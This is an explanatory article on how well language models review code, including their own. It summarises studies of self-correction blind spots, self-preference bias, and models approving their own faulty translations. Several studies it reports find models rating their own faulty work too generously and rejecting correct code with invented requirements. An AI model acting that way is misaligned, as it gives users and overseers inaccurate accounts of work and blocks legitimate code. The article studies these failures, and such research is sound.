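# Can AI systems catch their own errors? Self-review, repeated sampling and reviews from different perspectives

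## What self-review, repeated review and review by perspective are

Code review means reading a proposed change to a program to look for errors before the change takes effect. For decades, a second programmer did this. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, now do a growing share of it. The code they review often comes from a language model too, sometimes the same one. How well a model catches its own errors is an open question. Developers who find one review insufficient commonly run it again or split it among several reviewers that each look for one kind of problem.

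AI agents started more than 40% of pull requests (proposed code changes that await review) on GitHub, the largest host of program code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the US securities regulator that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's own code that month. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution and that no third party has verified the internal metrics.

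### A short program with four errors

Suppose a small firm asks a model for a program that runs every night, copies its users' letters to cloud storage, sends each letter to a text-recognition service that charges by the page, and saves the text with the appointment time it contains. The model writes this, in Python:

```python
for path in inbox.iterdir():
    try:
        link = storage.upload(path, public=True)
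    except UploadError:
        continue
    text = recognise(link)          # paid, per page
    when = datetime.strptime(find_date(text), "%Y-%m-%d %H:%M")
    save(path.name, text, when.replace(tzinfo=timezone.utc))
```

The option `public=True` lets anyone with the link read a user's letter, which is a security error. When an upload fails, `continue` moves on to the next file without a retry or a warning, so the letter is missing from the results. This is a reliability error. The loop never checks whether a file has changed since the night before, so the firm pays again every night for the same pages. The last line labels every appointment as Coordinated Universal Time, but the letters give local time, so a 9:00 appointment in Tokyo is recorded as 18:00 Tokyo time. This fourth error is an ordinary correctness error, and a reviewer told to look only for security holes, lost uploads or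 wasted money has no reason to report it.

Some of the four errors are easier to see than others. A reader can point to `public=True`. The cost error is a missing check, so there is no line to point to, and the time zone is wrong only because of a fact about the letters that the code does not contain.

### What the reviewer sees and returns

A reviewing model can receive the program alone, the program with the task description, or both along with the whole conversation that produced the program. The required output also varies. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the reviewer a programming problem and a draft solution, and told it to judge the draft without running any code. The reviewer had to return a complete program, which was either the unchanged draft if it was correct or a repaired version if it was not. Hidden tests then determined whether the returned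 program worked. A review that turns a failing draft into a working program is called a fix, and one that breaks a working draft is called a regression.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) instead asked for a list of findings, each with a location, description, type, severity and suggested repair. The third possible output is a verdict. Cloudflare's internal system, described in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), uses the findings to decide whether to approve a change, approve it with comments, withdraw an earlier approval or block it.

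The choice of output affects what an experiment can measure. Tests show clearly whether a corrected program works, but only for the behavior they exercise. The document program would pass any test that only compares the recognized text with the letter, even though it uses public storage. A list of findings can show that the reviewer noticed the storage problem, but not whether the repair would have worked.

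Self-review means that a model examines its own output. In the simplest version, the request for a review follows in the same conversation, so the model can still see everything that came before. Song also tested a second pass, telling the model in a further message that it may have missed something and asking it to check again from the beginning, especially the parts it had not mentioned. Fresh-session review moves the program to a new conversation. Song tested this with and without the original request. For cross-model review, Song gave the program to three other models, again with and without the request. Together these make ten arrangements.

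Whether the reviewer sees the request can matter as much as who the reviewer is. If the firm's request said that its letters give local times, a reviewer can catch the time-zone error by comparing the program with the request. A reviewer that sees only the program has to guess what the firm wanted. However, Song suggests that a reviewer that can check a program against stated requirements may look less closely at its other qualities.

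Repeated sampling is running the same model on the same prompt several times and combining the results. This is useful only because the runs differ. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A review takes hundreds of these draws, and early ones influence later ones. If the first finding happens to be about the upload, the next sentences will also be about uploads, and the model may finish without getting to the dates. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs are nearly identical unless the prompt changes.

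An assigned perspective is an instruction that limits a reviewer to one concern. Cloudflare runs up to seven such reviewers on a large change, including ones for security, performance and documentation. Its security reviewer gets a list of things to flag, such as ways around a login or passwords in the code, and a second list of things to ignore: theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions, missing extra defenses where the main one is adequate, and problems in code that the change does not affect. Cloudflare's engineers credit the second list with most of the benefit, because without it developers get so many speculative warnings that they learn to ignore them. Such instructions can direct a model's attention, but they can also suppress findings it would otherwise have reported, and the two effects are hard to tell apart from the output alone. Cloudflare also uses different models for different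 concerns, so its system varies the model along with the perspective.

### Recall, precision and F1

Take a program with 10 known errors and a review that lists 8 findings, of which 4 are right, each about a different error. Recall is the share of the known errors that the review found, here 4 of 10, or 40%. Precision is the share of the findings that are real errors, 4 of 8, or 50%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

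F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A reviewer that lists 100 suspected errors, including all 10 real ones, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Its F1 is 18%, while the ordinary average would be 55%. Coverage is the share of known errors found by at least one of several reviews.

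All of these measures need a list of known errors, which researchers often get by planting errors on purpose. A person or program must then match findings to those errors, and the matching rule is a weak point. Song's automatic matcher gives a finding three points if it names the same line as a planted error, one point if it is within five lines, up to four for shared keywords and one for the right error type. Two points make a match. A complaint about the variable name on the `public=True` line would therefore count as having found the security error. Correct findings also get counted as wrong. If a researcher had planted the first three errors in the document program and the time-zone error was there by accident, correctly reporting the time-zone error would lower a reviewer's precision. Song acknowledges both problems and did not check the matches by hand.

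### Pooling and voting

Several reviews can be combined by pooling, which keeps every finding and merges duplicates, or by voting, which keeps only the findings that enough reviewers agree on. In *Building a better Bugbot*, Kaplan (2026) describes a voting system that the software company Cursor used when it launched its review tool. The system reviewed the same set of changes eight times, in a different order each time so that the model would reason along different lines. It then grouped similar findings, discarded any that came from only one pass, and used another model to check the rest for false alarms. Kaplan calls the rule majority voting, but as he describes it, a finding needs only two of the eight passes to pass the vote. Cursor has since replaced the fixed passes with an agent that decides where to look.

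The difference between that rule and a true majority is large. Assume that each pass has a 30% chance of reporting a certain real error and a 10% chance of raising a certain false alarm, and that the passes are independent of one another. The binomial formula then gives these chances that each finding survives:

| Rule | Real error | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One pass alone | 30% | 10% |
| Eight passes, keep everything | 94% | 57% |
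| Eight passes, at least two agree | 74% | 19% |
| Eight passes, at least five agree | 6% | under 0.1% |

A strict majority vote misses this error far more often than a single pass does, but it helps with errors that most passes find. Runs of one model are not independent, which tends to bring all of these figures closer to those of a single pass.

A vote makes little sense when reviewers have assigned perspectives. Only the security reviewer has the job of reporting `public=True`, so a rule that requires two votes would delete its finding. Cloudflare pools the reviewers' findings, then has a coordinating model merge duplicates and drop whatever it judges speculative or false, reading the source code where it is unsure. The coordinator can also drop a real error. And if all three reviewers of the document program keep to their instructions, none of them will report the time-zone error to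 the coordinator.

### Three explanations for a missed error

Suppose the model that wrote the document program reviews it and reports nothing about the public storage. It may not have learned that this option opens a file to everyone. If so, it will miss the error in anyone's code, and a new session won't help because it uses the same model. A different model will help only if its training covered this point.

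Alternatively, the model has the knowledge but does not apply it to its own output, though it would flag the same line in a stranger's program. Song cites research by Panickssery and colleagues which found that language models favor text they generated themselves. The way models write may explain this. Diomidis Spinellis warns human reviewers in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that faulty generated code looks right, since a model writes by producing probable tokens. The effect should be stronger still for the model that wrote the code, as it has already rated that text as probable.

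Under this second explanation, whether a fresh session helps depends on what marks the output as the model's own. If it is the output's position in the conversation, the model should find the error once the program is pasted into a new conversation as a user's text. If it is the familiarity of the code itself, the model should still miss the error, because the code is just as familiar in a new conversation. Another model should do better in both cases, provided that it has the knowledge to find the error and does not write too much like the first model.

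The third explanation is that the earlier conversation biases the review. Perhaps the user had complained that the links asked for a password, and the model had answered that public links were the simplest solution. When the user asks for a review ten messages later, that argument is still in the text the model is continuing, so the model is more likely to write a review that agrees with it. Song earlier called this conversational anchoring. If this explanation is right, a fresh session with the same model should be enough to remove the bias. Switching to another model of equal ability should not help further, and that model might well miss the error too if it had to read the same conversation. Song's ten arrangements do not test that case, because the other models never see the conversation. The experiment can therefore compare the writing model with another model when both start fresh with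 only the program, but not when both have read the conversation.

In practice, the predictions are hard to tell apart. A stronger reviewer finds more errors in anyone's code, so its success on another model's program does not show that the writer was partial to its own work. A model may also miss an error by chance. A blind spot is an error that a reviewer misses consistently, and a single review cannot distinguish it from one that the model reports in three runs out of ten. But researchers can test for missing knowledge fairly directly by putting the same error in the model's own answer and in a user's message, then checking whether the model misses it in the first but catches it in the second.

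## The same error in a model's own answer and in a user's message

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) ran this comparison on 14 openly available models without special training in step-by-step reasoning. Each test item is a question with a wrong answer. Tsui put the wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The wording is identical in both cases, and only the label marking the text as the user's or the model's changes.

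The easiest of the three sets has 286 trivial items, such as 1 + 1 with the answer 3. In Tsui's example, the model explained that the sum is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its reply without a correction when the error was its own. The second set has 1,313 school word problems, and GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each worked solution. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems with incorrect solutions that language models produced without any inserted mistakes. One solution gives 60 as the number of ways to order five senators in adjacent seats, when the correct number is 120.

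### The blind-spot rate

Tsui defines the rate as follows:

blind-spot rate = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

An error counts as corrected when the model reaches the right final answer, as judged by another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message and 20 of the same 100 in its own reply has a blind-spot rate of 1 − 20/80 = 75%. If a model corrects none of the errors in the user's message, its rate is set at zero.

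Dividing by the correction rate for user messages is meant to exclude errors that the model could not have corrected anyway, but it also hides how many of those there are. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, corrected 65.2% of the errors in word problems when they were in the user's message and 1.9% when they were in its own reply, which gives a rate of 97%. On the hardest set, it corrected 18.1% and 2.0%, which gives a rate of 89%. The two rates are similar, but on the hardest set the model missed about four in five errors even in the user's message.

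The average over the 14 models was 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply reduced the blind-spot rate by 89.3% on average. These are the average shares of errors corrected:

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Model's own reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Own reply, then "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
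| Own reply, then "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |

"Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. The word probably works because people who write it usually go on to reconsider what they just said.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern. It corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply. Researchers could test few other closed models, because most do not let a user write the start of the model's reply.

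The result is limited evidence about self-review, because nobody asked the models to check anything. A model can stop after finishing a sentence in its own reply, but it is expected to respond to a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of labeling the error as the user's from the effect of starting a new turn.

### Errors the models made themselves

An inserted error may also be one the model would never have made, which may make it easier to correct. Tsui therefore collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then put them in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the dataset. In one dataset, the share rose to between 10.5% and 12.5% when the two sets of olympiad-level problems were excluded.

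Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to catch but misses in its own output. Even that bound may be slightly too high, because the errors were selected from the model's failures, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds for reasons unrelated to who wrote the first one. The remaining errors, around 90%, could be due to missing knowledge. The 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often a model overlooks its own mistakes in ordinary use, and Tsui warns against reading it that way.

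### Does training explain the blind spot?

Tsui's explanation is that the example conversations developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant contain few corrected errors. People who write or choose these examples prefer polished answers. In five common collections, the median example contains no correcting words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on", and 95% of examples contain at most one. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians are 30 and 170. Those examples are also much longer, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference.

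The models' answers show a similar difference. On the word problems, the models used 179.5% more correcting words when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own reply. On the harder problems, they used 73.6% more.

Changing the training is a better test. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples that include corrections, over 98% of them from outside mathematics, and the blind-spot rate fell by 76.0%. Part of that drop comes from the formula, because the rate also falls when the model corrects fewer errors in the user's message. On word problems, corrections in the model's own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while corrections in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which together brought the rate down from 97% to 35%. If corrections in the user's message had stayed at 65.2%, the rate would have been 44%, still a large improvement from a small amount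 of training.

Reasoning models fit the explanation too. Developers train many of them with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, so a model that corrects a mistake partway through still earns the reward. Tsui found little or no blind spot in these models, and some did slightly better on errors in their own reply. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 57% of the errors in its own reply, averaged over the three sets, and 90% with "Wait". DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model, corrected 91% without "Wait". But reinforcement learning changes more than how often corrections appear in a model's training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the results of the additional training.

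Users can switch reasoning on or off in the Qwen3 models without changing the underlying model. Qwen3-32B corrected 89.4% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off. Evidently, a model that has learned to correct errors may still rarely do so when reasoning is off. Switching it off to save time or money may therefore bring the blind spot back.

Tsui also compared the numbers that two small models compute while reading an error in their own reply and in a user's message. The average difference gives a direction in which those numbers can be shifted. Shifting them toward the "user" side raised the share of word-problem errors that Llama-3.1-8B corrected in its own reply from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. So the label causes part of the blind spot in this model. Adding "Wait" barely moved the numbers in this direction,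 so it must work mainly in some other way.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a rival theory that the blind spot comes from how an error spreads through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. Both accounts could be partly right, but any theory based on this mechanism alone has to explain why a few thousand training examples make such a difference.

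### A repeat with an explicit request to check

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept only the tasks where the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result, a request that Tsui's experiment did not include. In the other conditions, the model also saw a copy of the claim in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labeled as memory. The experiment covered nine models and 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks per combination.

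The request alone was often not enough. GPT-4o rejected the false claim in 40% of the mathematics tasks when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 90% when a user's message repeated it. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 53% and 93%. At least one of the new positions brought a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning hardly helped, so the gain did not come just from pointing at the error. Putting plain brackets around the copy raised Qwen2.5-72B's rejection rate from 17% to 33%, and the memory label raised it to 70%. The same model rejected none of the false claims when the prompt included a general warning that the intermediate arithmetic might be wrong.

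Reasoning models again had less to gain. gpt-oss-20B rejected 77% of the claims in its own reasoning, and moving them elsewhere did not significantly raise that rate. DeepSeek-R1 rejected all the claims in every condition, though each condition had only 10 to 13 trials. Qwen3-30B was an exception, rejecting just 53% with reasoning turned on. Putting the claims in a user's message made almost no difference, but the memory label raised its rate by 30 percentage points, or nine more rejections in 30 tasks.

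Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections of the false claim. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the claim, and moving the claim hardly improved their final answers. Working out the right answer may be enough for a mathematics problem, but a code reviewer has to report the error. If it works out the right time zone and reports nothing, the Tokyo appointment stays at 18:00.

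They also conclude that "Wait" is incidental, because a user's message without the word worked at least as well in most cases. This doesn't contradict Tsui's result, because they put "Wait" in the user's message, while Tsui put it in the model's own reply, where the label never changed.

### Reviews that spoil right answers

Every item in both experiments contains an error, so neither shows how often "Wait" or a request for an audit would lead a model to change something that was right. This was the main problem in earlier research.

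Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On a sample of 200 school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Huang and colleagues traced some of the gains reported in earlier studies to experimenters who used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so a review could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. With the same help, GPT-4's accuracy on the word problems rose to 97.5%. Without it, the models could not reliably judge which of their answers needed changing.

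Newer models usually don't get worse when they review their own answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found gains on most tasks. The largest gain was on a logic puzzle that involves finding true or false values that satisfy a long formula, a task where answers are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 76% to 94% on this puzzle without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, however, the same model corrected 12.75% of all answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy did not improve.

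Stav and colleagues did not test code, which probably contains both kinds of error. In the document program, the public storage is easy to check, but the time zone is not.

### Do models favor their own text?

A model's own work can differ from a stranger's in more than its label. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models pairs of news summaries and asked which was better. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all favored their own summaries over those by other models or by people. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text better or worse, the models' preference for it rose or fell accordingly. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers don't claim to have proved it.

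Later work has weakened the finding. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of capable models' preference for their own answers is justified because those answers are better. Harmful self-preference remains where the model itself got the question wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this harmful preference depends on who wrote the answer, since a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured how much the judge's preference changed. Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The two papers also differ on whether long reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. The 2025 paper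 found that it does, while Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence of this with their control in place.

Research on reasoning models still relies on inserted errors. For *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-5 wrote one false calculation per question, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and every model tested received the same ones. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to code review. Models wrote repairs for real software projects and rated the correctness of each from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the projects' tests to determine which repairs worked. When each repair appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working repair was rated above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated a repair in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so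 within the same reply.

The models recognized many of their own errors here, but they rated their faulty repairs too generously. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce this bias. Across the experiments, the bias was strongest when the model had actually written what it was rating, and it shrank or disappeared when the researchers inserted someone else's work into the model's turn. Tests with inserted errors can therefore overstate how well a model reviews its own work when it makes judgments of this kind. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias, so the reasoning models' good performance on inserted arithmetic errors may not carry over to code they wrote themselves.

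## Faulty code handed back to the model that wrote it

Two studies gave each model its own faulty code to review in a new conversation. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had models translate old programs and then asked them whether each translation behaved like the original. The models approved 83 (31.7%) of the 262 translations that behaved differently. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, returned 89 programs with proven security flaws, and the models flagged 70 (78.7%) of them.

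So the models missed about a third of their errors in one study and about a fifth in the other. The position effect that Tsui measured cannot explain these misses, because the code arrived in a user's message. Neither study reports how the same models judge correct code or how other models judge the same faulty code, and we would need both to interpret what these rates mean for self-review.

### A division with two results

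Python 3 replaced Python 2, and some old code runs in both versions but gives different results. In Python 2, 5 / 2 is 2, because dividing two whole numbers drops the fraction. In Python 3 it is 2.5. Take an old function that works out how many letters each clerk in an office should handle:

```python
def solve(letters, clerks):
    return letters / clerks
```

In Python 2, a line that uses `/` to divide 5 letters among 2 clerks returns 2. If a model translating the code to Python 3 copies the line unchanged, it runs without an error message but returns 2.5. The correct translation replaces `/` with `//`, which still drops the fraction.

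Reddy and colleagues collected 60 Python 2 functions of at most ten lines. Twenty contain traps like this one, 20 use features that Python 3 removed or renamed, and 20 need no change. Eleven models translated every function under three differently worded instructions, for a total of 1,980 translations. The researchers ran each translation and compared its results with those of Python 2, including the type of number. By this standard, the result of 4 / 2 also changes, from the whole number 2 in Python 2 to the decimal number 2.0 in Python 3.

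The trap functions changed their behavior in 262 of 660 translations. Each model then received the old function and its own translation, and had to answer yes or no to whether they behaved the same. The model was not told that it had written the translation. Division and other number problems accounted for 207 of the 262 changes, and the models approved 75 of those 207. They also approved 8 of 49 changes involving functions such as `map`, which returns a list in Python 2 but produces its items only on demand in Python 3.

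Some reviews described the problem correctly but still approved the code. One model wrote that Python 2 performs integer division here and Python 3 does not, then wrongly concluded, "Since the candidate code uses the same division operator, the behavior remains the same". In another review, the same model wrote that division works the same way in both versions. Its replies began with the verdict, so the explanation came too late to change it. Asking for the explanation first might work better, but Reddy and colleagues did not test this.

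The average of 31.7% describes hardly any of the models. Reddy and colleagues identify them only by number, and the counts below follow from their percentages:

| Model | Trap functions changed, of 60 | Changes it then approved | Share changed where no translation was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 25 | 25 (100%) | 0% |
| M4 | 22 | 18 (82%) | 0% |
| M2 | 35 | 27 (77%) | 0% |
| M8 | 23 | 6 (26%) | 0% |
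| M6 | 34 | 7 (21%) | 3% |
| M5 | 39 | 0 | 38% |
| M11 | 29 | 0 | 28% |
| M7 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| M3 | 15 | 0 | 5% |
| M9 | 9 | 0 | 2% |
| M10 | 9 | 0 | 0% |

M1, M2 and M4 produced 70 of the 83 approvals. The other eight models approved 13 of their 180 changes, or 7%. Reddy and colleagues write that five models missed essentially none of their changes, but their table shows six. A model's error rate did not predict how often it approved its own changes. M4 and M7 each changed 22 functions, but M4 approved 18 of them and M7 approved none.

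Two of the six perfect scores, those of M5 and M11, look doubtful. These models also changed the behavior of many functions that needed no translation, such as one that adds two numbers. The experiment limited every answer to 700 tokens, so some of these translations may be incomplete, and an incomplete function is easy to reject. Excluding M5 and M11, the models approved 83 of 194 changes, or 43%.

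The strict comparison of number types has the opposite effect. When the researchers ignored the type, the share of trap functions that changed fell from 39.7% to about 26.7%, so in roughly 86 of the 262 cases only the type changed. A reviewer could reasonably treat 2 and 2.0 as the same result. Reddy and colleagues do not say how many of the 83 approvals involved only a change of type.

### Code that a solver proved vulnerable

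Blain and Noiseux asked five models for 50 programs each, all for tasks where security matters. One request was for a C function that reads n whole numbers from a file and returns them as an array. Such a function has to reserve memory first, and the models typically wrote this:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line requests n times the size of one integer, which is usually 4 bytes. With 32-bit numbers the largest possible value is 2³² − 1, and a product above that limit starts again from zero. To check for this, the researchers used Z3, a program that takes a formula and searches for values that make it true. The formula here is n × 4 < n. In ordinary arithmetic no positive n satisfies it, but in 32-bit arithmetic Z3 finds n = 2³⁰ + 1, or 1,073,741,825:

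4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4

The program reserves 4 bytes, enough for one number, and then tries to store more than a billion. An attacker who controls n can make it write over other data in memory. Testing could miss this, because almost any value of n that a tester would choose works. Z3 covers every possible value of n, and if none satisfied the formula, it could prove that too.

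The proof applies to the formula, which may not match the program. Blain and Noiseux's analysis tool, COBALT, looks for suspicious lines and translates them into formulas, so a limit on n that the tool overlooks would be missing from the formula. The formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On most current computers, C calculates this product with 64 bits, and the same n leads to a request for about 4.3 gigabytes without wraparound. A reviewer that calls the line safe on such a machine may be right. The paper gives only the formula for overflow, yet 22 of the 90 proven programs are in Python, whose ordinary integers do not overflow.

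Blain and Noiseux confirmed some of their findings by triggering faults in six of the seven programs they selected. But they founded the company behind COBALT, so it would help if someone else repeated the analysis.

They gave 89 of the 90 proven programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The remaining request timed out. These are the results:

| Model | Programs flagged | Share |
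|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 | 67% |

A single program changes each rate by more than five points, so the order of the lower four is unreliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Blain and Noiseux call the result a generation–review asymmetry, meaning that the models wrote flaws they could recognize when asked to review the code. To see whether the models wrote these flaws because the requests hadn't mentioned security, the researchers repeated the 50 requests with an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. The share of programs that COBALT found vulnerable fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Mistral Large improved the most, from 66% to 54%, and Llama 3.3 70B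 got slightly worse. Blain and Noiseux suspect, but did not test, that most C code on the internet lacks the overflow check and that models reproduce this pattern from their training data.

To show the size of the gap, the paper compares the 78.7% with the 55.8% of programs that were vulnerable in a larger experiment with 500 requests and seven models. Subtracting one figure from the other is meaningless, because they come from different programs and partly different models, and the 78.7% is a share of flawed programs while the 55.8% is a share of all programs. The evidence for the gap is the 70 programs that a model wrote with a flaw and later flagged.

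### Why the two rates differ

The two questions encourage different answers. Reddy and colleagues asked whether two functions behave the same, and "yes" is the natural answer when a translation copies the dangerous line, because it looks exactly like the original. In a security review, the model is asked to find problems, so it has a reason to report one when it is unsure, which was always the right choice in this experiment.

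The errors also differ. Unchecked multiplication in a memory request is a standard topic in security guides, and a reviewer can recognize it from a single line. To notice the division error, a reviewer has to compare how two versions of Python treat the same symbol.

The prompts also name different concerns. Blain and Noiseux mentioned security but not overflow, while Reddy and colleagues mentioned behavior but not numbers. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how much such a hint can matter. The reviewer, from a different company than the model that wrote the code, received short Python programs that all passed the visible tests, though some failed hidden ones. With one added sentence telling it to find what the visible tests do not cover, it flagged 25 of the 56 faulty programs instead of 10, an increase of 27 percentage points. Flags on correct programs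 rose by 12.5 points, though that increase could be due to chance.

The two studies' miss rates are only 10 points apart, so a difference in wording or in the choice of models could easily account for the whole gap. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model in both studies, and leaving out three of Reddy and colleagues' 11 models would cut their miss rate from 32% to 7%. Even if all the cases were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

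### Correct code that reviewers reject

Blain and Noiseux gave the models no correct code, so a reviewer that flagged every program would have scored 89 out of 89. Reddy and colleagues probably have data on correct code. They list 1,979 reviews for 1,980 translations, so the models must have reviewed the correct translations too, but they don't report how many of those the models rejected. M7's perfect score could mean that it understands division in both versions of Python, or that it rejects almost everything.

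Reviewers do reject a lot of correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. Five models compared each solution with the task description without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a repair if the answer was no. These are the shares of correct solutions that the models rejected on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises:

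| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation and repair | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |

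The longest prompt made every model reject more correct code. The models usually accepted less faulty code too, but for GPT-4o the added wrong rejections outweighed this benefit. On MBPP it accepted 19 faulty programs when it gave only a verdict and almost none with the longest prompt, while its wrong rejections rose from 184 to 451. Asking for an explanation without a repair had mixed effects, with Mistral Small rejecting fewer correct programs. Asking for a repair may suggest to the model that the code is faulty.

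Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by the reason given. In 48%, the reason was a supposed logic error, often without an example of an input for which the program would fail. In another 14%, it was an invented requirement. For example, a reviewer might reject the division function for not handling an office with zero clerks, when nobody had asked for that.

Some of the rejections may be fair, because task descriptions can be ambiguous. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution may follow only one of several valid readings. Dong's faulty programs came from extended versions of the same two exercise sets, and 57 of the 110 got past every reviewer from three groups of models. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those 57, the description left it unclear what the program should do. Reddy and colleagues avoid this problem because the old function determines the correct result.

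The explanations were often unreliable even when the verdict was right. When a model correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval solution, its explanation nearly always described the symptom, such as a wrong output, but matched the actual type of bug only 44% to 65% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Blain and Noiseux counted a program as caught when the model identified it as vulnerable. They do not say the model had to name the flaw Z3 had proved, so some of the 70 flags may have been for something else.

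Jin and Chen also tried to filter out wrong rejections by running the original program and the model's proposed repair on tests. If the original passed, the filter could overturn the rejection. This lowered the average rate of wrong rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. But the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which the correct solutions are known to pass. Huang and colleagues criticized earlier work on self-correction for relying on much the same help from an answer key.

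*Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (Wang, 2026) provides a closer comparison for security reviews. Wang tested a system in which a fourth model checked the reports of three reviewers. Given 132 vulnerable functions and 130 repaired ones, the system flagged all the vulnerable functions. Its precision was 62.9%, which means it also flagged about 78 (60%) of the repaired ones.

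If Blain and Noiseux's models had the same 60% false-alarm rate, they would flag 79 of 100 vulnerable programs and 60 of 100 safe ones, so only 57% of their warnings would be right. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the figure would be 89%. The published result is consistent with both rates.

### Other reviewers for the same code

Neither study had a second model review the same faulty code, so neither can show that a model missed an error because it had written the code itself. M1 approved all 25 of its own changes, but its confused explanations of division suggest that it would have approved the same changes in another model's translation. The models tended to fail on the same functions, and at least eight of the 11 failed on a small core of them. This shows that the functions are hard to translate, but a model that makes an error in translation may still notice it in review, as M5 and M7 apparently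 did.

The missing comparison, in which all 11 models review all 262 changed translations, would have been cheap. It would take 2,882 model calls, and Reddy and colleagues estimate that repeating their whole experiment, with nearly 4,000 calls, costs about $3.40.

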